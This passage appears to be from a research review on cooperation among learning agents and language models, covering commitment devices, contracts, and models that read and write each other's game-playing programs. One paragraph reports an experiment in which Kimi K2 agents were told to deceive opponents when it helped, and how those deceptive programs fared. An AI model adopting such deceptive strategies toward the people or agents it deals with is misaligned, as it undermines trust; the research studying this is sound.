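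In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without an agreement, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so their cooperation came from the commitment device. They also refused to commit when their partner proposed to defect.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a game in which no single-round agreement can help both players:

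| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses A** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **First player chooses B** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Option B is dominant, so both players choose it and get 0. If they take turns choosing A, each loses 1 in one round and gains 2 in the next, averaging 0.5 per round. The agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several rounds at a time. In a separate test with a public goods game, they agreed more than 99% of the time in groups of up to ten.

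The researchers compared their method with independent learners, agents with a trained mediator, and agents using a version of Haupt and colleagues' contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator came second when it was trained only to maximise the total payoff. The agents with contracts and the independent learners ended up defecting.

Contracts therefore did worst in Zhu and colleagues' study and best in CoopEval. The difficulty in both is finding a good contract. The learners in the first study had no hand-designed set of contracts to choose from and never found one that both would accept. A language model can write a suitable contract after reading the rules, and in CoopEval only one player had to write one.

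### Models that read each other's programs

Tennenholtz showed that programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but until recently people had to write those programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can understand and write them.

The researchers first gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. The test didn't measure whether models can predict how a program would respond to their own program, which is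 harder and matters for commitment.

In the second experiment, Kimi K2 agents wrote programs to play ten rounds of the running Prisoner's Dilemma for them. They did this ten times, and could study their opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The programs could also read each other during play. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and others were told to deceive when it helped.

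The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. In a simulation of selection similar to CoopEval's, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both types.

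It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first of ten attempts and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs like tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. Since each program played ten rounds, agents could cooperate through ordinary reciprocity without using the other program's code.

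*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a more systematic way to write one program in response to another. A language model reads the partner's code, writes a reply, and revises it using error messages and the resulting payoffs. With o4-mini, this method quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but its results were unstable in a game where two agents gather food together. The agents wanted the same outcome in all of these games, so neither had a reason to break a promise.

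Researchers could isolate the effect of reading code by having language models write programs for a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without access to the opponent's program. Without access, defection is dominant, so any cooperation would come from the models' dispositions or mistakes.
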